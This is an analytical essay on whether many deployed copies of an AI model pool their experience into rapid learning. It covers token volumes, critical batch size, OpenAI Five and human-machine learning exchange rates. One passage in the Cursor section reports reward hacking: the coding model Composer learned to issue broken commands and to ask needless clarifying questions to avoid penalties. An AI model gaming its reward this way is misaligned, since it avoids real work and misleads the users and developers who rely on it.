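### The forecast against 2025 and 2026

AI companies seldom disclose how much computation their largest training runs use. Davidson's rough estimate for GPT-4 implies about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so Steinhardt's 2030 model would need about 500 times as many, or 10²⁸. Enough hardware for that existed by the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts 48,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, with a combined peak speed of about 4.2 × 10²² operations a second at low precision. At a fifth of that speed, to allow for higher precision and idle time, the racks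 could do 10²⁸ operations in two weeks. A developer with a tenth of them would need about four and a half months. A run of this size is therefore possible, but these figures don't show whether anyone has done one.

ChatGPT has probably passed the number of users Steinhardt assumed. It was about to reach a billion weekly users in July 2026, according to internal data that Hess reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026). By November it had 1.2 billion, according to an OpenAI product head whose interview was covered in IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Steinhardt assumed 250 million daily users, which ChatGPT would match if its weekly users came on an average of one and a half days a week. At his rate of one person-day of text for every 250 daily users, 1.2 billion weekly users would give between 1,900 years of learning a day, if each came once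 a week, and 13,000, if they all came daily.

Published token counts remove the need to guess how much each user asks for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2024 that its models generated about 100 billion words a day (quoted in Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think*). That equals the output of about 185,000 people thinking without pause, or about 500 years of thinking a day. Thompson (2026), in *Output per frontier AI model*, quotes a speaker who guessed in December 2025 that an AI company might be generating around 10 trillion tokens a day. That would equal 14 million human-speed copies, or 38,000 years a day, which is fifteen times Steinhardt's figure and more than four years ahead of the forecast date.

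The volume grew so quickly partly because companies run much smaller models than the one Steinhardt had in mind. His figures for training compute and years of work imply that the 2030 model would need about 2 × 10¹³ operations per token, which corresponds to roughly 10 trillion weights. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, so it needs around 300 times less arithmetic per token. Companies could therefore run as many copies as he predicted, but of a much smaller model.

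### Converting Google's tokens into people

Google publishes larger totals, but they have to be broken down before they can be converted into human time. Google processed about 480 trillion tokens a month across all its products in May 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion a month a year later, according to Value The Markets' *Google's Token Processing*. The later total is 1.2 billion tokens a second. If every token counted as thought at 500 tokens a minute, Google would be running 144 million human-speed copies, which would do 394,000 years of work a day.

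Epoch AI thinks the total very probably includes tokens the models read as well as those they write. For illustration, it assumes 8,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written, which leaves about 130 million written tokens a second. Google doesn't publish the real ratio, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table applies the three request sizes from Epoch AI's capacity estimates to Google's total:

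| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Human-speed copies | Years of work per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 130 million | 15.6 million | 43,000 |
| 25,000 | 46 million | 5.5 million | 15,000 |
| 128,000 | 9.3 million | 1.1 million | 3,100 |

The top row is probably the most accurate for Google, because much of its traffic is short search queries. The bottom row would bring Google's total almost back to Steinhardt's 2,500.

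The tokens read should be compared with human reading speed, about 400 tokens a minute. With the 8,000-to-1,000 split, Google's models read 1.07 billion tokens a second, as much as 160 million people reading without pause, or about 440,000 years of reading a day. People learn a great deal from reading, but a running model doesn't change its weights when it reads, and much of the text isn't new, so the reading figure may not be the more relevant one for a claim about learning.

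Software agents make this worse because they call a model many times to finish one task and send it the record of their earlier steps each time. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study of traffic on a service that connects developers to many companies' models, reports that agents reread their own work dozens or hundreds of times. Agents sent 79% of the service's tokens by November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. Over about the same period, the service's weekly traffic rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens. Some of that growth comes from models rereading the same pages, which adds years of experience without any new material.

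Other totals have grown just as steeply and are hard to interpret for the same reason. China's daily use reached 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024, according to government figures reported by CGTN (2026). Google's business customers were using 7 billion tokens a minute through direct connections to its models when Google (2025) reported its third-quarter results. The figure rose to more than 10 billion in Google's *Q4 earnings call* and to nearly 32 billion a year after the first report (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). At 500 tokens a minute per person, 32 billion tokens a minute match 64 million people if every token counts, but only about 7 million if we count just the tokens the models wrote and those were one in nine.

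Token counts can overstate work even when they are accurate. At 500 tokens a minute, a person gets through 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that some current agents for analysis and software engineering use between a few million and a few tens of millions of tokens to do a person's day of useful work. An agent that needs 5 million tokens would do about one day of work for every 21 days in the converted total.

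## Whether lessons learned by many copies add up

If a million people each study for a day, nobody ends up with 2,740 years of study, because people can pass on what they learned only by explaining or demonstrating it. Steinhardt's estimate assumes, for a reason that comes from Hinton, that copies of a model can share what they learn much more effectively.

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, attributed the ability of chatbots such as GPT-4 to learn thousands of times more than any one person to sharing between copies. A digital model's weights work the same way on any suitable machine, so thousands of identical copies can each study a different dataset and pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. A brain's connections are useful only in that brain, so a pupil has to learn by imitating what a teacher says and does, which Hinton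 called "a slow and painful process".

In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimated that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share. At 160 words a minute and a generous ten bits a word, a person would need more than a thousand years to speak that much information. But the size of the exchange doesn't show how much the copies learned, because many of them may be sending nearly the same message.

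### How copies share what they learn

During training, each copy gets a different handful of examples and produces an output for each. An algorithm then works out, for every weight, how much a small change would have raised or lowered the error. This list of numbers is called a gradient. The machines average the gradients from all the copies, and every copy changes its weights by the same amounts to reduce the error, so the copies are identical after the update. All the examples that go into one update form a batch.

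In ordinary training, copies of a model pool what they learn after every batch, rather than learning separately for a month and then combining their lessons. A gradient describes how to improve one particular set of weights, so once two copies' weights have diverged, a change that helps one may harm the other.

Each copy's gradient is a noisy estimate of the direction that would most reduce the error over all the data. Averaging gradients from more copies makes each update more accurate, but with diminishing returns, as in an opinion poll. A poll of a thousand people is much better than a poll of ten, but a poll of a million is hardly better than a poll of a hundred thousand. Extra copies also don't increase the number of updates.

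This matters most for lessons that few copies encounter. If one copy in a million meets an unusual fact, its proposed change counts for a millionth of the average. Engineers can compensate by taking larger steps for larger batches, but only up to a point, because too large a step overshoots and makes the model worse. Past that point, adding copies dilutes each copy's contribution.

### The gradient noise scale

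McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where that point lies. Let *G* be the true gradient, averaged over all the data, and let tr(Σ) be the total variance of the gradients from single examples. The simplest version of their *gradient noise scale* is

*B*<sub>noise</sub> = tr(Σ) / |*G*|²

The noise scale, *B*<sub>noise</sub>, is large when the gradients from single examples vary a lot and their average is small. Suppose a model has one weight, its true gradient is 0.1, and the gradients from single examples have a variance of 10. The noise scale is then 10/0.01, or 1,000 examples. With the best step size, an update from a batch of *B* examples makes 1/(1 + *B*<sub>noise</sub>/*B*) of the progress that a perfectly accurate update would make. A batch of 100 makes 9% of that progress, a batch of 1,000 makes half, and a batch of a million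 makes 99.9%.

Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of updates *S* and the number of examples *E* needed to reach a given level of performance:

(*S*/*S*<sub>min</sub> − 1)(*E*/*E*<sub>min</sub> − 1) = 1

Here *S*<sub>min</sub> is the fewest updates that could ever be enough, and *E*<sub>min</sub> the fewest examples. McCandlish and colleagues define the *critical batch size* as *E*<sub>min</sub>/*S*<sub>min</sub> and predict that it roughly equals the noise scale. If a task needs at least 10,000 updates and at least 10 million examples, the critical batch size is 1,000:

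| Examples per batch | Updates needed | Examples needed | *E*<sub>min</sub>/*E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010,000 | 10.1 million | 99% |
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million | 91% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million | 50% |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,010 | 10 billion | 0.1% |

The last column can serve as an estimate of *p*, the share of the copies' lessons that survives when a developer combines them. If each copy contributes one example per update, going from a thousand copies to a million halves the training time but uses 500 times as much experience.

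McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size ranged across tasks from 20, for a network that compresses photographs of house numbers, to more than 10 million, for the video game Dota 2. It typically grew at least tenfold during a training run. Early on, nearly every example teaches the same lesson, so a few are enough. Later, the remaining lessons differ from one example to the next, so a large batch contains more of them. Large numbers of copies are therefore most useful for difficult subjects and for models that already know the basics, which is roughly the situation Steinhardt had in mind.

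### Measurements on language models

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and recorded how many updates each batch size needed to reach the same error. They defined the critical batch size more strictly, as the largest batch that wastes no more than 20% of the data. It hardly depended on model size but grew with the amount of training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that, under their rule, the critical batch size grows with the 0.47th power of the amount of text, so a hundred times as much text makes it about nine times larger.

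Most later measurements put the threshold higher. For a run on 10.4 billion tokens, Zhang and colleagues' rule puts it at about a million tokens per batch, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost no loss of quality at two million.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training saved versions of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, using several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens. The largest batch that didn't harm training was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as this threshold rose, they trained the smaller model to a slightly lower error with 43% fewer updates. The noise scale, the 2018 shortcut for predicting the threshold,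 underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, so it isn't reliable for these models.

The trade-off formula doesn't always hold. It implies that a larger batch always needs more data to reach the same error. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, tested it under a now common training schedule that keeps the step size constant for most of the run. The larger batch needed more data while the target error was high, but less once the target was low enough. Each target also had a minimum batch size below which the model couldn't reach it. Pooling can therefore improve what copies learn together as well as save time.

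Even so, a larger batch cannot replace updates altogether. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted hundreds of training runs with the equation

error = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*M*<sup>β</sup> + *C*/*K*<sup>γ</sup>

where *N* is the number of weights, *M* the batch size in tokens, *K* the number of updates, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. An infinite batch would remove the third term but leave the fourth untouched. The best batch size grows with about the 0.57th power of the amount of text. With a hundred times as much text, a developer should make the batch 14 times larger and perform seven times as many updates, and those have to happen one after another.

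A million copies that each process 500 tokens a minute would fill Merrill and colleagues' 17-million-token batch every two seconds. To keep most of what the copies learn, the developer would have to update the weights about 43,000 times a day. Steinhardt's figures imply a model with some 10 trillion weights, so updating it that often would put a heavy load on the network between the machines. If the developer instead averaged everything into one update an hour, each batch would be about 1,800 times the critical size. By the 2018 formula, 2,740 years of experience would then count as about a year and a half.

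The developer could avoid most of that loss by saving the hour's data, splitting it into 1,800 batches and training on them in order. This works when the copies are reading, because the text stays the same when the weights change. It works less well when they learn from their own actions, because the saved actions came from an earlier version of the model.

### OpenAI Five

The best-documented test of learning from action on this scale is OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2. Two teams of five players control characters called heroes and try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained the system by self-play, in which the model played against itself, and rewarded it for winning and for smaller successes along the way. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions two games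 to nil, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though it could handle only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

By OpenAI's count, its system played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months. Because of restarts, it trained for only 180 days of that period, averaging 250 years of play a day. The games ran at about half real time, because the machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once as they could at full speed. At half speed, playing 250 years a day required about 180,000 simultaneous games.

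Up to 1,536 GPUs each computed gradients from their own sample of recent play. The system averaged these gradients and made an update about every two seconds. Each update used a batch of up to 2.9 million timesteps, or about 109 hours of play. A timestep is one observation and one decision, and each second of play has 7.5 of them.

To see how well this experience added up, Berner and colleagues trained smaller versions of the system for about a week with different batch sizes. With a batch of 983,000 timesteps, the system reached a given level of skill 2.5 times as fast as with a batch of 123,000. The larger batch used eight times as much play per update but needed two-fifths as many updates, so the system took 3.2 times as many years of experience to reach the same skill.

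If the 2018 formula applies, this result implies a critical batch size of about 270,000 timesteps. McCandlish and colleagues had measured a noise scale of at least 10 million for the same game, and at that scale the larger batch should have been more than seven times as fast. Part of the gap probably comes from testing early in training, when large batches help least, and the speed-up did seem to grow with skill. Berner and colleagues also didn't adjust the step size for each batch size. The larger batch was still worthwhile for OpenAI, which reached superhuman play in two months and might have needed five or more with the smaller batch.

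Old data caused more trouble. At first the machines sent in their data only after a complete game, which could take up to two hours. By then the model had been updated thousands of times, and gradients computed from the old play were often useless or harmful. The system published a new version of the weights every 32 updates. In the experiments, data about eight versions old, or a few minutes, slowed training considerably. OpenAI therefore had the machines send in data after about every half minute of play and fetch new weights about once a minute.

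Training on each piece of play two or three times also halved the speed of learning, and training on it eight times could stop the model from ever becoming competent. Staleness remains a practical problem in training language models. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running and training these models, describes a system called Miles that holds the model's attempts in a buffer and lets the developer reject those produced by weights that are too old.

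After the match, OpenAI trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for the original system, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the original. If play was proportional to computing power, Rerun became the better player after about 9,000 years of play, compared with 45,000 for the original.

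OpenAI Five had spent much of its training on older versions of the game and with less effective settings. The engineers had changed its network or environment more than twenty times without restarting training, and its skill levelled off below Rerun's. The other 36,000 years still had some value because the engineers used them to learn how to train the system. But those lessons went into the engineers' code and knowledge, and a count of the model's years of experience doesn't separate them from what the model learned.

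### Lessons that depend on earlier lessons

Some lessons make sense only to someone who has already learned others. Ten copies of a student could each study a different language and, if their brains could be merged, produce someone who speaks all ten. But if each copy took a different year of a ten-year physics course at the same time, the nine who skipped the first year couldn't follow the lectures.

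Steven Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) estimates how long it might take to train an AI whose learning algorithm resembles the brain's. It assumes that such a system needs about 30 years of experience to reach adult ability. At the rate of computation used to train the game-playing system AlphaStar (10²³ operations in 14 days), simulating 30 years of brain activity would take 140 days, or about 80 seconds of experience per second. Byrnes leaves open whether the system could also have "parallel experiences", with ten copies living through ten different things and one learner ending up with all the lessons. In the extreme case where it couldn't, extra hardware would help only by making the single learner faster. At Byrnes's speed, that learner would gain 80 days of experience a day, while a million copies at human speed would gain 2,740 years a day between them.

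Neural networks are clearly not at this extreme, since they learn from large batches all the time, but they have some of the same problem. Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size is nearly zero at the start of training, so thousands of beginners learn little more together than a few would. In self-play the dependence is stronger, because the lessons come from the opponent. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. It couldn't learn to counter a clever strategy until some version of it had discovered it, and adding games only helped it finish each stage sooner. At one update every two seconds, its 180 days of training came to nearly eight million sequential updates.

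It is hard to say how much of human knowledge has this structure. Copies can divide up broad subjects, such as vocabulary, case law and the habits of a million different customers. Advanced mathematics is deep, as are skills that a learner can practise only after mastering simpler ones. Byrnes thinks it highly unlikely that an AI would need tens of thousands of hours of experience in strict sequence, because he expects it to learn mostly from books, videos and virtual environments that developers can speed up. That would shorten the sequence, but the AI would still have to learn some things before others.

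### Updating a model from its use

Since ordinary use leaves the weights unchanged, Steinhardt's chatbot would learn from its million conversations only if the developer also trained it on them.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described two models that it trains on data from their use. The first, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept or reject. Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, says rolling out an update takes one and a half to two hours.

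The second is Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained how Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result before releasing it. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. Each billion tokens equals nearly four years of human thought at Steinhardt's rate. In comparisons between versions, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, which are modest gains for so much experience.

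Cursor's five-hour cycle is a compromise between two problems that OpenAI also met in Dota 2. Cursor cannot wait long between updates because it wants nearly all its data to come from the version it is about to update. But it cannot update every few seconds, because users' reactions are so noisy that it needs large batches to make any progress.

Poor feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Cursor threw away examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both faults, but pooling had spread them to every copy as efficiently as it would spread a useful skill. As tasks get longer, users will give Cursor clearer feedback, but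 less often.

Tab and Composer in effect learn the same lesson from millions of people. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argued that the most valuable lessons are more specific, such as how one company works and which mistakes the model tends to make there. He estimated that AI developers use 30 to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, and none of that work improves the model. He knew of no deployed model whose weights were updated differently for different users, because one person's sessions provide too little data for the usual training methods.

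Some developers hope to avoid such updates by letting the model keep a record of everything it has seen on the job. Patel grants that models learn efficiently from text in front of them, but the record takes up a lot of memory. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, it grows by 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much as the weights store per token of training text. Six months of full-time work at 500 tokens a minute is about 30 million tokens, so the record for one user would take up nearly 10 terabytes. Newer designs compress the record, but Patel still expects lasting skills to require changes to the weights.

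Giving every customer a separate set of weights would also be expensive because providers keep their chips busy by processing many cases together with one shared set. At a 2023 panel held by CBMM, a centre for research on intelligence at MIT, Hinton pointed out that this is no longer possible when each case has its own fast-changing weights. Small add-on sets of weights would reduce the cost, but they would still keep each customer's lessons separate, leaving the copies in the position of Hinton's teacher and pupil.

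Pooling the lessons in shared weights could compromise privacy, because a model trained on one company's secrets might reveal them to a competitor. Many businesses forbid suppliers to train on their code or documents. Training on a narrow stream of new material can also damage what a model learned earlier, because all of its knowledge is stored in the same weights.

Patel's preferred remedy is on-policy self-distillation. A model that has worked through a long session, with the full record in its context, acts as teacher to the same model without the record. Training adjusts the student's weights until its predictions match the teacher's, token by token. This gives the student far more guidance than a single reward at the end would, and it doesn't require an automatic check of the outcome. The student should also forget less, because the method changes only what is needed to match the teacher's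 results, instead of making the student memorise the transcript.

Patel suggests that by the end of 2027, an AI might work alongside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up, and have what it learned distilled into the base model for everyone. That would be much closer to Steinhardt's picture than anything Cursor has described. But it would also mean combining lessons from copies that had spent a week in different jobs, and a delay of a few minutes was enough to slow OpenAI Five's training.

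## How much a machine learns from a year of experience

A million copies of a model running at human speed gain a combined 2,740 years of experience in a day. Converting that into human-equivalent years of learning requires knowing how many years of experience a machine needs to make the progress a person makes in one. The simplest way to estimate this is to take a skill that both people and machines have learned and divide the amount of practice the machine needed by the amount the person needed.

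### Exchange rates from games

OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 before beating the world champions. Clayton reported in *OpenAI bots played 180 years of Dota 2 a day* that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said people need up to 20,000 hours to reach a professional standard. Since 45,000 years is 394 million hours, the system played about 20,000 hours for each hour of practice by a professional who needed the full 20,000. For a player who turned professional after 12,000 hours, the ratio is about 33,000 to one.

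Brockman also said that the system, which was then playing 180 years a day, got through 100 lifetimes of experience every day. By a lifetime he meant the practice it takes to become a professional. At 20,000 hours per lifetime, the number is closer to 80. Even with that much practice each day, the system took months to produce one team.

Better training methods lower the rate considerably. Rerun, the version OpenAI later trained from scratch, overtook the original after about 9,000 years of play, which brings the rate down to between 4,000 and 6,600 to one. The Dota 2 rates already include the loss from combining copies' lessons in large batches, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

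StarCraft II gives a similar result. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that DeepMind's AlphaStar studied 18 years of human games and then played about 13,300 years of games against itself to reach the game's Grandmaster league. A person can become competitive in well under a year of play, so the rate is above 13,000 to one.

### Exchange rates from language

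Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), made the same comparison for language. He assumed that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much language as a person takes in by adulthood, and 200 trillion is a million times as much.

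These ratios treat the trained model as the equivalent of one adult, which understates how much the model has learned. It was trained on text about law, medicine and chemistry in many languages, a range that no 18-year-old has read. If it learned as much as a thousand people know combined, the rate for each person's worth of knowledge would be a thousand times better. But it may still fail at things that any adult can do. The ratio is most informative for skills that both have, and least informative as a measure of total knowledge.

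### What a million copies would learn in a day

At a million to one, a million copies running for a day learn what one person learns in a day. At 50,000 to one, they learn what one person learns in 20 days. The rates from games give somewhat more:

| Basis of the rate | Years of experience per year of learning | Learning by a million copies in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Text, 200 trillion tokens | 1,000,000 | 1 day |
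| Text, 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 | 20 days |
| OpenAI Five | 20,000 to 33,000 | 30 to 50 days |
| AlphaStar | more than 13,000 | less than 77 days |
| Rerun | 4,000 to 6,600 | 150 to 250 days |

For text, this calculation assumes that a copy takes in as much language in a day as a person does. But Steinhardt's copies process 500 tokens a minute around the clock, or 720,000 a day, while Patel's figures imply about 30,000 a day for someone growing up. A million copies would process 720 billion tokens in a day, which is 7% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, or 0.4% of one of 200 trillion. If the whole training set equals 18 years of learning, that day equals between 24 days and 1.3 years. These results are 24 times higher than those from counting days, but even the higher one is only about 1/2,000 of Steinhardt's 2,500 years.

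### The lifetime anchor

Counting computation instead of experience gives a very different answer. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) considered six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train an AI capable of transforming the economy. One of them, the lifetime anchor, uses the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over 30 years.

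Steinhardt's forecast implies a model that uses about 2 × 10¹³ operations per token. At 500 tokens a minute, each copy performs 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a sixth as many as a brain. A million copies therefore do as much computation in a day as about 170,000 brains, or as one brain does in 460 years. If they learned as much per operation as a brain, they would gain 460 years of learning a day, which is 8,000 to 170,000 times the 1 to 20 days from Patel's comparison.

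AlphaStar illustrates why the two methods disagree. It played 13,300 years of StarCraft during training, which took about 10²³ operations. By Cotra's estimate, a brain performs that many in roughly three years. AlphaStar's network was much smaller than a brain, so each hour of play required very little computation. It learned very poorly per hour of play but fairly well per operation.

The lifetime anchor is weak because it assumes a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Davidson's rough estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4 equals 20 lifetimes of 30 years each. GPT-4 knew more facts than any person, but METR puts its time horizon at about four minutes, far shorter than one would expect after 600 years of learning. Cotra gave most weight to hypotheses based on existing neural networks, whose median estimates ran from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, at least ten million times the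 lifetime anchor. The figure of 460 years a day therefore better describes what the hardware might achieve with a brain-like algorithm than what current models achieve.

### Evolution and upbringing

According to the LessWrong post, most of the gap between people and machines comes from unfair comparisons. A neural network starts with random weights, while a person playing a new game already knows about objects, gravity, ladders and keys.

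Its best evidence is an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who removed such clues from a simple platform game. For example, they replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks and hid which surfaces a player could stand on. Disguising the main clues together raised the time people took to finish from under two minutes to more than twenty. Many players said they had resorted to memorising moves. A learning program tested on a smaller game was largely unaffected when the researchers removed clues about what objects were and did, because it had never used them.

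Some of this prior knowledge might come from evolution. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store what a network learns in training. He puts its size at 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, since 3 billion base pairs at two bits each come to 0.75 gigabytes. He thinks evolution more likely produced a good learning procedure and good goals for it, and that people still acquire the equivalent of trained weights during their lives.

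The LessWrong post accepts that the genome limits what people can inherit, and suggests that inherited drives such as curiosity explain part of the gap. Agent57, a program rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, in which points are so rare that many earlier programs failed.

Upbringing is harder to dismiss, and driving is the usual example. Patel says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its driving software, and Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours for Tesla and 6.7 million for Waymo. A 16-year-old has been awake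 for about 93,000 hours, so Tesla's total is about 3,600 times as large, but Waymo's is only about 70 times as large. Waymo falls within Patel's range only if one also counts the billions of miles it simulates.

Byrnes agrees that comparing a few dozen hours of lessons with a car company's whole dataset is unfair. But he points out that no existing algorithm can spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, someone would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. In reply, the post's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system would match human drivers after about two years of varied driving. Such a system would probably be too big for a car's computer.

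### Sensory data

Patel's 200 million tokens include only language, but a child also sees, hears and touches things. How much this adds depends on the method of counting. The LessWrong post estimates visual data from the optic nerves, which have about a million fibres per eye. It assumes that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, based on measurements in guinea pigs, and allows for the overlap between the two eyes. On these assumptions, a child has received about 300 terabytes of visual information by the age of 12. The text used to train the largest open models, about 40 trillion tokens, contains roughly 20 terabytes of information after allowing for how predictable English is. By this measure, the child has received about 15 times as much data as the model, which reverses the gap.

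Patel allows only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses up to adulthood. That would still reduce the gap to between 100 and 20,000 to one. His main reply is that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in even less language than his estimate of 200 million tokens. Byrnes makes the same point, adding that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is probably visual.

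Blind people provide strong evidence that general intelligence does not depend on the volume of visual data, since they would otherwise be at a large disadvantage, and they are not. Sensory experience may still be important, because a blind child learns about objects by handling them. But the evidence suggests that a person can learn what matters from a small fraction of those 300 terabytes, which would make people very efficient learners.

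### Larger models and the Chinchilla law

Another possible explanation is the brain's size, because larger models need less data to reach the same performance. The LessWrong post estimates that the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, compared with a rumoured 10 trillion weights in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, which is very uncertain, the brain is 15 times larger.

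The Chinchilla scaling law describes this relationship. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their prediction errors with the equation

error = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from having too few weights, and the third is the extra error from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues put α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who corrected the fit, put them at about 0.35 and 0.37.

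Patel uses the law to argue that size can't explain the gap, because even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. His calculation starts with a compute-optimal model, one whose developer has divided a fixed amount of computation between weights and data in the best way. For such a model, the size term equals β/α times the data term, so the two are nearly equal. Infinitely many weights would remove the size term. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the total error, and the developer could reduce the data by a factor of

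(1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>

This factor is about 8.5 with the original exponents and 7 with the corrected ones, for compute-optimal models of every size, so Patel's factor of ten is slightly too high. Dividing a rate of 50,000 to one by 8.5 or 7 would leave a gap of about 6,000 or 7,000 to one.

The limit is higher for models that are small for the amount of data they use, which developers often prefer because they are cheaper to run. For a model with 32 billion weights and 40 trillion training tokens, the two sets of constants imply that unlimited size would reduce the data needed by a factor of 35 to 125. By the LessWrong post's calculation, 32 billion weights is about the most that could fit in the memory of the computer in Tesla's cars. Size may therefore explain much more of the gap for cars than for frontier language models, if driving follows a similar law.

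Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve from current models. The law can't rule that out, because its constants describe one family of neural networks trained in one way, and a different learning algorithm could have different constants.

### Why each further year teaches less

The Chinchilla law also implies that no single exchange rate can apply throughout training. The table converts text into years at Patel's rate, 11 million tokens a year, and gives the extra error from limited data with the corrected constants:

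| Training text | Years of human exposure | Extra error from limited data |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million tokens | 18 | 1.92 |
| 20 billion | 1,800 | 0.36 |
| 2 trillion | 180,000 | 0.066 |
| 200 trillion | 18 million | 0.012 |

Increasing experience from 18 years to 1,800 reduces error by 1.56 units. Another hundredfold increase, from 180,000 years to 18 million, reduces it by only 0.054 units. A rate of 50,000 to one is therefore an average over a whole training run, in which the early years reduce error much more than the later ones.

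At 500 tokens a minute, a million copies take 28 days to process 20 trillion tokens. If all of it were fresh text, the 29th day would reduce the remaining data term by about 1.3%. By Steinhardt's figure, that day would add another 2,500 years of learning, the same as the first day.

A small fall in prediction error can still reflect valuable learning. Once a model has learned grammar and common facts, what it has left to learn is rarer and often harder, such as how to predict the next step of a difficult proof. The law measures how well a model predicts text on average and doesn't directly measure how much a person would value the improvement.

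### Learning after pretraining

Steinhardt's million copies would run an already trained model, so his estimate depends on how efficiently a trained model learns something new. The preparation humans get from evolution and childhood is then a much weaker explanation for any gap in learning efficiency, because the model has already trained on trillions of tokens.

Patel thinks the rate remains poor. He says an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice. This suggests a gap of a few hundred or a few thousand to one in attempts per problem, and the model also works on more problems. However,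 Patel's evidence is mostly job advertisements from data companies, and he doesn't give a measured ratio for any skill.

The LessWrong post notes that a model can learn without changing its weights. A frontier model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. For this kind of learning, the exchange rate between machine and human experience may be close to one to one. But the model retains what it learned only while its context contains the text or notes about it.

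The post also argues that developers haven't tried very hard to use less data, because more text usually cost less than the computation needed to learn more from each page. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs of related documents so that it could write new variations on the documents in its training set. Adding these variations produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have produced.

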